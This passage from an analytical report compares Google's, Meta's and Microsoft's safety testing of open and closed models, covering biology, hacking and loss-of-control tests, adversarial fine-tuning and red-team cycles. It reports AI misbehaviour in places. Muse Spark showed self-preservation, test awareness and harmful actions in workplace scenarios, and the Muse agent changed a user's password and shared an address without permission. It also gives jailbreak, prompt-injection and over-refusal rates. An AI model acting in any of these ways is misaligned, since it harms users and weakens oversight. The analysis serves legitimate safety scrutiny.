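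A direct test of Gemma would have been most useful for hacking. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached Google's alert threshold for hacking in 2025, when it could solve half of the hard challenges. If Gemma 4 31B is as close to Gemini 2.5 Pro in hacking as it is in science, it may have reached that threshold too. Google responded to Gemini's result with continuing mitigations, but for Gemma it could have done little except add more safety training or decide not to publish the model. Google already had the challenges and the software to run them, so testing Gemma on them would have cost very little compared with training it.

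The rule of thumb will be harder to defend for the next Gemma, because it works only when a stronger model has clearly passed. Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, told Axios in July 2026 that Google's models had not yet reached a critical level in biology, and that Google wouldn't launch a model that had reached one without appropriate mitigations. Three months later, thezvi reported that Google, in its summary for Argon, couldn't rule out that the model had reached various thresholds. He doesn't list them there, and some may be lower warning levels. Still, if Google is unsure whether a larger model is below a threshold, it can't infer that a smaller one is. It would have to test the smaller one directly, including after hostile fine-tuning. Google hasn't faced this yet, because Gemma 4 was still the newest general-purpose Gemma in late November, according to Google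 DeepMind's *Model cards* page.

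## How did Meta's safety work change when it closed its best model and later opened one?

Meta tested its models for severe dangers much more thoroughly, and published far more of the results, once it stopped releasing its best one openly. When it returned to open releases in August 2026, it kept only part of that practice. It tested whether Muse Glimmer, a small open model, could help with chemical and biological weapons, but inferred the ratings for hacking and loss of control from a stronger closed model. In October it gave the much larger Muse Spark Open extra safety training because anyone could download it. But a closely related model had needed protections on Meta's own servers to reach an acceptable rating, and Meta did not explain in its announcement how the open version could do without them.

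Opening and closing models can't explain all of these changes. Between the releases of its earlier open Llama models and Muse, Meta rebuilt its AI division under new leaders, its models became more capable, and California began to require large developers to publish safety assessments. Meta would probably have done some of the extra testing even if it had kept its best model open.

### Llama and Code World Model

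While Llama was Meta's best model, the company had no stronger closed model from which to infer a rating, and it couldn't recall the weights. Both facts should have led it to test heavily before release, but it left much of the safety work to the companies that used the models. Transformer's *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction*, a polemical opinion article from November 2024, points out that Llama's "safety layer" was an optional download and that one study removed Llama 2's safety training for $200. Meta's own researchers found that Llama 3 complied with clearly malicious prompts up to 26% of the time, and wrote that they expected companies to add guardrails wherever they used it.

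Meta's hacking tests from this period also understated what models could do. In 2024, researchers at Google raised the top score on one of them from 5% to 100%, mainly by letting models reason step by step and use tools.

Meta published no assessment for Llama 4, but later in 2025 it published a preparedness report for Code World Model, an open model for programming. Meta tested the model for dangerous capabilities, found it weaker than other open models, and concluded that releasing it was safe. The tests left out malicious fine-tuning because Meta assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models.

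That assumption doesn't hold for an open model, because one expert can remove the refusals or train the model on dangerous material, then publish the result for people with no expertise. OpenAI had published its retraining study of gpt-oss that August, so the method was already public.

Meta's conclusion about Code World Model may still have been right. Meta compared the unmodified model with other unmodified models, which is fair if retraining would add about as much dangerous capability to each. Refusals probably didn't hide much of the models' abilities either, since many such tests use harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, which models rarely refuse. But the comparison could only show that Code World Model was no more dangerous than its rivals, not how dangerous any of them would be if someone retrained them.

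### Muse Spark, the closed flagship

In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, a division less than a year old. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called the model a clean break with Llama. Meta kept the weights private, though Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include new open models.

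Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, covers all three dangers in the company's framework. For weapons, Meta tested scientific knowledge, laboratory troubleshooting and use of specialised software. It also tested what it calls bottlenecks, the steps where real attackers tend to fail.

The bottleneck results are the most interesting for comparing open and closed models, because Meta compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models.

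| Bottleneck | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Carrying out the operation | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

On two of the three sets, a downloadable model already did as well as Muse Spark or better. Meta still concluded that Muse Spark without safeguards was "high risk", because it couldn't rule out that a public release would contribute materially to a catastrophe. Meta therefore judged its closed model by an absolute standard. A developer that cared only about marginal risk could have concluded from the same table that Muse Spark added little risk outside chemistry.

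Meta's framework allowed a release only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "moderate or lower". Meta described three kinds of safeguard: refusals on dangerous topics, systems that detect and deter people who keep trying, and monitoring of users' behaviour over long periods. It tested the refusals on the deployed product. Muse Spark refused 98.0% of one set of dangerous biology questions, while GPT-5.4 refused 75.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 59.2%.

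The other two safeguards depend on Meta seeing the traffic. If an attacker asks 1,000 questions like those in the test, a model that refuses 98% of them answers 20. When the model runs on Meta's servers, the 980 refusals also warn Meta, which can close the account long before the attacker collects 20 useful answers. Meta doesn't see the refusals on a downloaded copy, and the attacker can ask again or modify the model to stop refusing.

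Meta rated Muse Spark's hacking risk "moderate or lower" from the start. The model solved 65.4% of the challenges in Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag problems, on the first attempt, while Anthropic reported 93.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. It solved none of ten longer, more realistic scenarios. To assess loss of control, Meta tested whether the model could speed up AI research, deliberately do badly on safety tests, or evade monitoring, and whether it tended to deceive or resist being shut down. Meta gave this risk the same rating, though it saw some self-preservation in artificial settings.

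Outside groups also tested Muse Spark. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, found that the model recognised it was being tested at the highest rate Apollo had seen. Meta investigated and found that this awareness had affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities. Irregular, a security company, tested the model's hacking skills on two of its private test suites and described the work in *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. A human red team found a handful of working jailbreaks, and Meta fixed most of them in its Meta AI assistant before launch.

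In May, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said Muse Spark was unsuitable for open release. The April findings would justify that view, since at least two of the three safeguards against weapons misuse could work only on Meta's servers.

Meta kept up the same level of reporting on its closed models. *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), published in June, covers a mode in which the model reasons for longer, for which Meta kept the same safeguards. In July Meta released Muse Spark 1.1, which it also offered to outside developers, who could connect it to their own tools. The model's hacking scores had risen sharply. It solved 92.9% of the Cybench challenges on the first attempt, and Meta could no longer rule out "high risk" for hacking without safeguards. This was a cautious judgment, since the model still solved under 1% of the tasks on two harder tests, where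 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 14.8% and 26.0%.

For that version Meta also tested a "helpful-only" variant, which had no refusal training, to find the upper limit of what the model could do. Meta gave a small group of outside users access before the general launch and consulted specialists with decades of experience in biodefence. The helpful-only test is relevant to Meta's open models because the variant resembles what a downloader gets after cheaply training away the refusals.

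### Muse Glimmer, a small open model

Four months after Muse Spark, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with about 30 billion weights. Meta compressed it to fit on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. It is meant for agents that use tools and write software on a person's own computer. Meta's model card describes the safety work. Unsloth, which makes software for running and adapting open models, hosts copies of the card and the weights.

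Meta did not classify Glimmer as "Frontier AI" because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta's framework therefore did not require an assessment, but the company's preparedness team did one "as a matter of prudence". Google published less than this for Gemma 4, an open family that includes a model the same size as Glimmer.

The team directly tested Glimmer only on chemistry and biology. The table combines the card's figures with those Meta published for the two closed versions of Muse Spark. All figures are percentages, and a higher figure means a more capable model.

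| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6-27B | Kimi K3 | Muse Spark 1.0 | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Molecular biology (MBCT) | 41.5 | 50.6 | 45.9 | 58.9 | 54.4 | 53.2 |
| Human pathogens (HPCT) | 52.3 | 54.0 | 48.7 | 59.6 | 55.7 | 61.9 |
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 37.0 | 43.5 | 33.7 | 48.0 | 49.7 | 52.0 |
| Weapons-related biology, multiple choice | 86.5 | 85.9 | 84.8 | 89.1 | 88.4 | 89.0 |
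| Weapons-related chemistry, multiple choice | 75.2 | 80.5 | 74.8 | 84.2 | 85.6 | 87.0 |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 80.2 | 75.8 | 69.1 | 81.9 | 87.3 | 88.0 |

Small differences between the reports mean little, because Meta's figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a rival model, changed by up to about two points on these tests between April and July even though the model was the same.

Glimmer scored below Kimi K3, a much larger Chinese open model, on all six tests. Among models its size, it scored highest on two and below Gemma on the other four. Meta concluded that the model was "unlikely to materially enable new threats upon release". It had made the same kind of argument for Code World Model, with weaker support. Meta also ran its bottleneck tests on Glimmer and rated the model "moderate or lower" on those too, but the card gives no scores for them.

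Google hasn't published weapons-related tests of Gemma 4, but Meta's table includes some, to argue that its own model was ordinary. In April, Meta had tested the closed Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same six subjects. Gemma 4 31B scored about 3 points lower than Gemini on virology troubleshooting, 10 points lower on human pathogens and 14 points lower on laboratory protocols, but slightly higher on molecular biology. These results mostly support Google's assumption that Gemma is weaker than Gemini in the areas that matter, though the margin in virology is narrow. Meta tested Gemma only as Google released it, without retraining.

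### What Glimmer's inferred ratings rest on

Meta didn't test Glimmer directly for hacking or loss of control. It inferred a rating of "moderate or lower" for both because Glimmer is broadly weaker than Muse Spark 1.0, which had that rating. This inference holds for an open model only if the original rating didn't count protections that stay on Meta's servers. The hacking rating for Muse Spark 1.0 mostly left out those protections, though not entirely.

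In April, Meta based its hacking rating for Muse Spark mainly on the gap between what the model could do and what the framework's scenarios would require. It measured the model's hacking abilities without product filters. It also mentioned the model's refusals, which it had tested on the deployed system, and described its monitoring for cyber misuse as "an additional compensating control". Glimmer has no such monitoring once someone has downloaded it. If the gap in ability was large enough to justify the rating alone, the inference still holds, and the word "additional" suggests that Meta thought it was. But Meta never published a hacking rating for Muse Spark 1.0 that excluded the monitoring.

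Meta used Muse Spark 1.0, the April version, as the reference for Glimmer. Three months after that version, Meta couldn't rule out "high risk" for version 1.1, so only 1.0 had a reassuring rating for Glimmer to inherit. Relying on that rating is legitimate if Glimmer really is weaker than 1.0 at hacking. Glimmer's lower scores on all six biology tests are consistent with that, but its card contains no hacking scores. The card says Glimmer was distilled from a larger model, which it names only as "Muse Spark", while ICT Business' *Meta CEO says superintelligence is essential for global economy* reports that it was version 1.2. If so, Glimmer learned from a model that came after the big jump in hacking ability. A small distilled model can be worse than an older large model at most tasks but better at the one its teacher was good at. Glimmer's strongest results are in using tools over many steps,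 which hacking requires.

Meta could have settled this by running Cybench on Glimmer, as it had already done for Muse Spark. That would have cost very little compared with training the model.

In April, Muse Spark ran only inside Meta AI, where an attacker couldn't connect outside tools, and Meta assessed it in that setting. Meta called its tests of agents under attack a baseline for the future because most of the threats didn't apply yet. Those threats do apply to Glimmer, which Meta built to work with any agent software.

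The inference for loss of control is stronger in one respect, because the dangers Meta had in mind, such as a model quietly sabotaging its own tests, require a lot of ability, and Glimmer has less than Muse Spark. It is weaker in another, because a less capable model isn't necessarily less prone to harmful behavior. In a test of whether models take harmful actions in artificial workplace situations, where 0 is the best score, GPT-5.4 scored 0, Muse Spark 1.0 scored 47.7, and Muse Spark 1.1 scored 1.1. The card doesn't show where Glimmer falls between the two Muse Spark versions, and that can't be inferred from Glimmer's ability rating.

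To make Glimmer safer in ordinary use, Meta trained it on examples of safe conduct, then rewarded it for following safety policies without refusing legitimate requests. It also used specially made data to teach the model to handle personal information carefully. The results were mixed. In a privacy test, Glimmer shared information it shouldn't have in 26.4% of cases, compared with 12.1% for Gemma and 53.4% for Qwen. In a test of hidden instructions planted in material that an agent reads, attacks succeeded 28.4% of the time against Glimmer and 25.6% against Gemma. Such attacks succeeded 0.7% of the time against Muse Spark 1.1, but Meta used a different version of the test, so the comparison shows only the rough size of the gap. People who run Glimmer as an agent with access to files on their own computer probably have much less protection than users of the closed model.

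According to the card, Meta evaluated Glimmer for common uses such as chatbots, with safeguards filtering prompts and answers. These tests are less informative about a downloaded copy than Google's tests of Gemma 4, which left the filters out. Meta recommends that anyone who deploys Glimmer add guardrails, much as it did for Llama 3. The card doesn't give refusal rates for the model by itself, doesn't mention adversarial fine-tuning or a variant without refusal training, and names no outside tester.

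Glimmer had more testing than the previous section found for Gemma 4, but far less than Muse Spark. For a 30-billion-weight model, the lighter testing is defensible in biology, where Meta measured what it claimed. In hacking, Meta relied on an assumption it could have checked.

### How did Muse Spark Open meet the thresholds?

On the day it released Glimmer, Meta promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI* (2026). It released them 66 days later, on 15 October, as Muse Spark Open. Meta hasn't attributed the wait to safety work, so the cause could equally have been engineering, such as making the model run on Apple's computers. Arab48, relaying a SiliconANGLE report, describes the model as version 1.2 with extra safety training for use outside the controls on Meta's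 own services.

Meta reports strong safeguards across the risk categories it measured, but its announcement that the model met the thresholds for release contains no ratings. This is a large omission, given that earlier models had ratings.

| Model | Access | Chemical and biological weapons | Hacking | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.0 (April) | Closed | High before safeguards | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |
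| Muse Spark 1.1 (July) | Closed | High before safeguards | High not ruled out before safeguards | Moderate or lower |
| Muse Glimmer (August) | Open | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower (inferred) | Moderate or lower (inferred) |
| Muse Spark Open (October) | Open | Thresholds met | Thresholds met | Thresholds met |

Version 1.2 is the direct successor of 1.1 and is unlikely to be much less capable. Meta therefore had to find a reason why such a model was acceptable without monitoring and account bans.

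Perhaps Meta counted the refusals trained into the weights as the safeguard. These had become much stronger by July. In one set of jailbreak attacks, run without filters around the model, the success rate fell from 25.2% against Muse Spark 1.0 to 0.5% against 1.1. (Meta's April report gave 44.6% for 1.0 on a test of the same name, so Meta must have changed the attacks or the scoring.) Server-side filters seem to have added little protection against jailbreaks in April, when attempts to get help with hacking succeeded 9.0% of the time against Muse Spark alone and 8.2% against the complete Meta AI product. Someone who downloads the model and leaves it unmodified would therefore get most of the measured resistance, and the extra training may have raised it further.

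That helps against casual misuse, and against people who use the model through a hosting company. It does little against anyone who retrains the model, as OpenAI's study of gpt-oss showed. In its announcement, Meta recommends TorchTitan for tuning Muse Spark Open further. Retraining a model this large would be hard for an amateur at home, because it takes even more memory than running the model. But one well-equipped group could retrain it once and publish the result.

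Another possibility is that Meta judged the model against what was already available, as it had for Code World Model and Glimmer. Meta could have made this argument from the biology table, where Kimi K3 beats Muse Spark 1.0 on three of the six tests and 1.1 on two, one of them by only a tenth of a point. Kimi K3 also beat Muse Spark Open on a programming test by 85 to 76.4, according to Arab48, though Muse Spark Open did better at choosing and using tools. If an attacker could already download Kimi K3, Muse Spark Open probably added little to what the attacker could do.

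On this reading, Meta applied an absolute standard to the closed model and a marginal one to the open model. Open release can't be undone, which is a reason to do the opposite. Meta could argue that monitoring a closed model prevents some harm whatever rivals do, but it hasn't publicly made that argument for this release.

Meta also changed its framework between July and October, but the evidence mostly suggests that the thresholds stayed the same. Three days before it released Muse Spark Open, Meta launched Muse Wonder, a stronger closed model, under the renamed framework. Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) reports that Meta couldn't rule out that the model would reach the high-risk threshold for chemical and biological misuse without safeguards, and judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower" with them. The categories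 were therefore still in use. The article mentions no such finding for hacking, although Meta had made one for the weaker Muse Spark 1.1. The article may have left it out, or Meta may have raised its threshold for hacking.

Finally, Meta may have learned something that lowered its estimate of the risk. Its "high" ratings partly reflected uncertainty, and better tests between July and October could have shown that these models give less help than it had feared. Or the extra training could have suppressed dangerous knowledge as well as teaching the model to refuse. Either result would be good news, so Meta would have had good reason to publish it prominently.

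The most likely explanation seems to be a combination of stronger refusals and comparison with rivals. It fits Meta's earlier open releases and doesn't assume any undisclosed result. If so, the statement that the model "met the thresholds" is true in Meta's terms, but outsiders can learn little from it about what a retrained copy could do.

### The test that would settle it

An adversarial fine-tuning test would largely answer the question, but Meta's announcement doesn't mention one. Meta refers readers to the *Muse Spark Open model card* for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report "soon", which doesn't appear to have come out. Meta may have done the test and left it for the report, but if it had retrained an 816-billion-weight model to be as dangerous as possible and found the result acceptable, it would probably have said so in the announcement. OpenAI made its retraining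 study a main part of its case for gpt-oss.

Meta had less to build than OpenAI did, because it already had a helpful-only variant of Muse Spark 1.1 and the weapons and hacking tests to run on it. Making and testing a similar variant of 1.2 would have covered the easiest and most likely attack, which is removing the refusals. But Meta may already have been able to predict the result. It had concluded that 1.1 without safeguards was high risk in biology, and it would probably have reached the same conclusion about 1.2. Meta would then have had to justify the release with the marginal-risk argument alone.

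Specialised retraining would cost more, and Meta would also need it for the marginal comparison. To show that Muse Spark Open adds little to Kimi K3, Meta would ideally retrain both, or at least compare its own retrained model with the unmodified rival, as OpenAI did. The evaluation that Code World Model's report excluded in 2025 is thus the one that matters most for Meta's largest open release. The report's reason for excluding it is even weaker now, since a group that can afford the hardware for a model this size is likely to have the expertise.

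Meta has some control over who downloads the model. Mixpeek, a software vendor, describes the weights as "gated" on Hugging Face, meaning people must accept conditions or request access before downloading them. This can deter casual misusers and gives Meta a list of names, though several cloud companies also distribute the weights. Meta doesn't seem to want a narrow audience. According to TechCentral.ie, Wang expects developers in China to use the model and welcomes that.

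### Muse Wonder and the criteria for the next release

Meta launched Muse Wonder on 12 October, three days before it released Muse Spark Open, so opening Muse Spark no longer meant giving away its best model. This order fits Wang's stated reasons for keeping the best technology closed, but it also fits a plan to sell the new model and give away the old one. The Irish Times' *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta has reached AI ‘frontier’* (2026) reports that Meta sells the best versions of Muse Wonder directly to businesses.

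If safety were the main reason, one would expect the decision to change only when the model's capabilities or the available safeguards changed. Muse Spark was unsuitable for opening in May, but by October a later version, probably a more capable one, was suitable. Of the visible changes in between, only a round of extra training was safety work by Meta. The others were stronger open models from China and a better closed model of Meta's own.

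Meta also gave Muse Wonder the more extensive safety work that it gives its closed models. According to NewsBricks' *Meta Launches Muse Wonder AI Models With Advanced Coding* (2026), Meta claims that the model has the company's strongest safeguards so far against misuse for weapons and hacking, while still letting defenders use its hacking skills. SC Media's *Meta releases new AI models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* reports that the model took no harmful actions when tested for misaligned behaviour as an agent, a type of test on which Muse Spark 1.0 had done badly. As with Muse Spark Open, Meta promised to publish the full safety report later.

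Meta's closed releases aren't always cautious, however. The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg's decision to pull the trigger on Meta's AI agent* describes the release of Muse, a closed agent that can operate apps for its users. Meta had held it back over safety concerns. In an August meeting, after a 14-person startup's rival agent became popular, Zuckerberg said Muse was ready despite the risks, according to three people who knew about the meeting. Two of them said Wang and Nat Friedman, the head of AI products, knew about worrying test results, including a case in which the agent changed a user's password without permission. Meta launched Muse on 8 September. A spokesperson denied that the startup's success prompted the launch and said Meta had delayed the agent for several months "to make sure we got this right".

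The agent has since had a few lapses, such as giving a user's address to a seller without permission. Meta can correct faults like these on its own servers, so launching the agent early is more forgivable than releasing weights early would be. But if the account is accurate, competition can cut short a safety delay at Meta.

The board approval of release criteria that Zuckerberg promised in August could be a check on Meta's release decisions. When Muse Wonder came out, he said that each lab should be responsible for the safety of its own models. Board approval is compatible with that position because the board is part of Meta. Meta didn't mention the board when it announced Muse Spark Open, so it isn't clear whether the board approved the thresholds the model met.

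The board could help most with open models by deciding what counts as a safeguard. If refusals that a downloader can train away count, almost any model with good refusal training could pass. If they don't, Meta could open a model it considers high risk before safeguards only on the ground that similar models are already available, and the board would have to say so openly and set limits on that argument. Meta's current criteria don't seem to require the board to decide this, and Muse Wonder's successors will make the decision harder to avoid.

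## What safety work does Microsoft do on Phi and on its closed models?

Microsoft trained its open Phi-3 models in repeated rounds to avoid harmful content, and an internal team attacked the candidate models between rounds. Microsoft's accounts of Phi-3, Phi-3.5 and Phi-4 do not mention adversarial fine-tuning or tests of whether the models can help with chemical or biological weapons. Microsoft uses filters, staged releases and monitoring on its closed models, but it cannot apply these to models that people download. It is hard to judge whether its open or closed models get more safety work, because many of the strongest models Microsoft sells come from OpenAI, which does much of the safety work on them.

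### The break-fix cycle

Microsoft developed its method for Phi-3, a family of models with 3.8 to 14 billion weights that it released in April 2024. Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, call the method a "break-fix" cycle. It has five steps:

1. The developers gather examples of safe answers. They used public datasets, some of which they improved by having OpenAI's GPT-4 rewrite the answers, and made their own examples for weaknesses that earlier testing had exposed.
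2. They train the model on these examples, mixed with ordinary ones. In one stage the model learns to imitate good answers, and in the next it learns to prefer the better of two answers.
3. They run safety and quality tests on several versions and choose candidates for release.
4. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which works independently of the developers, tries to make the candidates produce harmful content.
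5. The developers list the weaknesses that the tests and the red team found, and use the list to choose the next round's training examples.

Haider and colleagues mention "multiple" or "several" rounds but don't give a number. They found that repeating the cycle fixed many more problems than a single round of training would have. After the cycle, the models gave 75% fewer harmful answers to the red team's prompts, averaged across types of harm.

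That figure probably overstates the protection against new attacks. The developers used the red team's findings to choose training examples, and the paper doesn't say whether they used separate prompts for the final measurement. If they didn't, part of the improvement shows only that the models had learned to handle those particular attacks.

XSTest is a more independent check. It is a public set of 200 harmful prompts, which a model should refuse, and 250 harmless ones, which it should answer.

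| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| Phi-2 (Microsoft, 2023) | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemma 7B (Google) | 95.5% | 21.6% |
| Llama 3 8B (Meta) | 81.5% | 2.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.0% | 0.8% |

Phi-2 refused almost nothing, while Microsoft's Phi-3 models refused most harmful requests. But the Phi-3 models weren't clearly safer than their rivals. Llama 3 refused more harmful prompts than Phi-3-mini and Phi-3-medium, and it refused far fewer harmless ones.

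The red team considered two kinds of attacker. The "low-skilled" attacker asks for harmful content directly. The "intermediate" attacker uses published jailbreaks, disguises requests in simple codes, or starts with innocent questions and gradually escalates. Both only type messages, so they could attack a hosted chatbot too. Neither retrains the model, which is the main thing someone who downloads it can do that a chatbot user can't.

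### What changed with Phi-3.5 and Phi-4

Phi-3.5, released in August 2024, was better at languages other than English. Fluent speakers tested the larger Phi-3.5 model by hand in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. It usually refused direct requests and resisted common jailbreaks in all four languages. But when the testers spread a role-play over several messages, it produced sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech in every language. Haider and colleagues report this weakness but no fix. Protection also varied by language, with the smaller Phi-3.5 model refusing 88% of a set of malicious prompts in German and only 60% in Japanese.

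For the Phi-4 family, which it began releasing in December 2024, Microsoft kept the cycle and added safety training in more languages. One of the new models accepted speech, so the red team focused on spoken prompts in eight languages. Microsoft reports that Phi-4 refused more harmful text and image requests than earlier versions and resisted jailbreaks better. Its summary gives no overall figure comparable to the 75% for Phi-3 and refers readers to the Phi-4 technical reports and model cards for detailed results.

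A safety fix for an open model may not reach the people who download it. In 27% of test prompts, Phi-4 guessed sensitive things about a speaker from their voice, such as their personality or country of origin. Microsoft reduced this to 0.4% by adding a written instruction not to do it. That instruction isn't part of the weights, so someone who runs a downloaded copy has to know about it and add it.

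Microsoft has since released open models with different risks. Fara-7B operates a computer on a user's behalf, so it can take wrong actions as well as write wrong text. Microsoft has published a separate case study of how it evaluated and tested the model before release.

### Has Microsoft tested Phi as an attacker would use it?

Haider and colleagues report no tests of Phi-3 under adversarial fine-tuning. The red team's tests included phishing, hate speech, sexual content and violence, but the paper describes no test for help with chemical or biological weapons. Microsoft's later summary of its work on Phi-3, Phi-3.5 and Phi-4 doesn't mention either kind of test.

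Microsoft's 2025 transparency report describes using "adversarial fine-tuning" to generate prompts that were better at exposing weaknesses. This differs from OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, which made the model itself more dangerous.

Microsoft first published its Frontier Governance Framework in February 2025, too late to apply it to Phi-3, Phi-3.5 or the first Phi-4 models before their release. Newer Phi models are probably too small to fall within its scope. If Microsoft did rate one, the framework would allow a "low" risk rating for weapons if the model didn't respond to questions about developing them, or responded only with public information. Users can remove Phi's refusals, so testers would have to remove them before rating the model.

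Instead of running such tests, Haider and colleagues argue that Phi-3 had no meaningful effect on marginal risk, because larger models and other open information were already available. The red team ran the same harmful-content tests on Gemma, Mixtral and Llama 3, but those tests compare how the models behave and don't measure what a retrained copy could do.

The argument was still reasonable for Phi-3, which Microsoft considered competitive with GPT-3.5, by then an old model. It probably holds for later Phi models too. Even OpenAI's maliciously retrained gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model, stayed below "High", so a Phi model with 15 billion weights is unlikely to reach it. Phi's training may also have helped, because Microsoft uses highly curated and synthetic text that may contain less about pathogens than ordinary web data, although it hasn't published a measurement of this.

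A test would still take few extra resources, since Microsoft already has a red team and partners with expertise in weapons. If Microsoft skipped the test, it was most likely because it expected to find nothing.

### What a count of red-team operations shows

Microsoft's AI Red Team conducted 67 operations in 2024, which Microsoft says covered every Phi release and every OpenAI flagship model it added to Azure. The team conducted more than 100 in 2025, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*.

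These figures are good evidence that Microsoft didn't skip a step for its open models that it applied to its closed ones, but they are a poor measure of the effort spent on either, because operations can vary in size. A manual test in four languages counts as one operation, and so could a brief check of a small update. SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* reports an earlier count of 80 operations covering 100 products, of which only 24% were models and the rest were apps, plugins and assistants. If the 2024 operations had a similar mix, roughly 16 of the 67 involved models, open and closed combined.

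The number of red-team operations can also rise while coverage gets thinner. Microsoft's teams submitted more than 1,300 generative AI products and features for review in 2024, or about 19 for each red-team operation. From July 2025 to June 2026 they submitted nearly 2,500, or up to 25 for each operation if operations continued at the 2025 rate. Submissions therefore grew faster than operations, but this is only a rough indication of coverage because the periods don't match exactly and product teams also do their own red teaming.

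### The models Microsoft trains and keeps closed

Microsoft calls the closed models it trains itself MAI, after its Microsoft AI division. MAI-Thinking-1, its first large reasoning model, has about a trillion weights and uses 35 billion of them for each token. Microsoft trained it without distilling other companies' models and did the safety work in-house, according to Microsoft's *MAI-Thinking-1* page.

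Microsoft's developers examined MAI-Thinking-1 for harmful content, misuse for hacking, and risks from letting it act as an agent. They gave it to selected customers first and opened a public preview in August 2026. The model has a model card from Microsoft AI and a technical report that covers safety red teaming, according to the blogger zrss in *MAI-Thinking-1 技术报告阅读*.

MAI-Thinking-1 isn't clearly a frontier model in the legal sense either. The blogger says the main training run used 30 trillion tokens, which is about 6 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual formula (6 × 35 billion × 30 trillion). That is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but the reinforcement learning that followed may have pushed the total over it.

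Microsoft gives more detail about its image generators, MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2. It removed explicit violence and child abuse imagery from the training data, then tested MAI-Image-1 without filters. The model produced some harmful images in response to adversarial prompts. Microsoft added filters for prompts and images, then more detectors for cases the filters missed. Finally, it made the filter for images of children stricter, accepting that this would block some harmless pictures. For MAI-Image-2, it kept these safeguards and had people review more than 2,000 images.

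MAI-Image-1 also went through a cycle of breaking and fixing, but the corrections Microsoft describes making after training are all outside the weights. Microsoft corrected Phi-3's weaknesses by training the model again, so those corrections were included in the released weights.

In November 2026 Microsoft announced more closed models, including MAI Code 2 for programming and MAI Cyber 2 Flash for security work, which it limited to a small group of customers. According to The Indian Express, Microsoft claims that the security model beats GPT-6 Astra on one security benchmark at less than 2% of the cost per task. OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" for hacking. One benchmark doesn't show that the two models are equally dangerous, but Microsoft's first screen uses general benchmarks and could miss a specialised model like this. Microsoft may have assessed the model directly, and limiting access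 is a sensible precaution whatever its rating.

Microsoft AI head Mustafa Suleyman told Reuters that his top priority was preventing harmful actions by AI, and that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had focused his attention on safeguards (The Korea Times, *Microsoft unveils AI models for coding, cybersecurity as it takes on Anthropic*, 2026). In September, his division had opened a public consultation on a code of conduct for the MAI models, *Humanist AI in practice* (2026).

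### The OpenAI models it resells

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through Azure and uses them in its Copilot assistants, as Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute* describes. OpenAI does their safety training, capability tests and risk rating. Microsoft then red-teams each flagship model and adds its own filters. Customers need Microsoft's approval to fully control those filters.

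Microsoft also investigates and acts against misuse of its hosted services. Its investigators found that an international group had used stolen customer credentials to break into generative AI services, changed what the services would do, and resold the access with instructions for making harmful content. Microsoft cut off the access, sued, named four of the group's developers in February 2025, and seized a website the group relied on. Microsoft reports that every AI incident it handled in 2024 involved deliberate misuse, but its incident team would probably not have learned of misuse of downloaded copies of Phi.

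### Why the two lines are hard to compare

Microsoft does only part of the safety work on a model it resells. Suppose OpenAI does 100 units of safety work on a flagship model, Microsoft adds 10 before offering it on Azure, and Microsoft does 30 on a new Phi model. Microsoft would have done three times as much work on the open model as on the closed one, but the closed model would have received more than three times as much in total. Neither comparison would show how a model being open affects the way Microsoft treats it.

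Microsoft says it worked over the past year with ten firms that specialise in general AI risks, and with eight firms and government institutes with expertise in severe dangers such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It doesn't say how this work was divided among Phi, MAI and the OpenAI models.

Phi and MAI are the fairer comparison because Microsoft trains both. But the closed model is far larger and a different division built it, so a difference in testing could reflect the models' capabilities or the two teams' habits. The best pair to compare would be Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B and MAI-Thinking-1, which are both reasoning models from 2026. If Microsoft published how many hours its red team spent on each, outsiders could at least see whether the difference in effort was larger than the difference in size would suggest.

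The distinction may also weaken as Microsoft licenses MAI weights to customers, who could run the models without the filters. Microsoft would then need to build safeguards into the weights of models much stronger than Phi, but its published work on those models is mostly about safeguards outside the weights.

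## How do Alibaba, Mistral and xAI treat their open and closed models?

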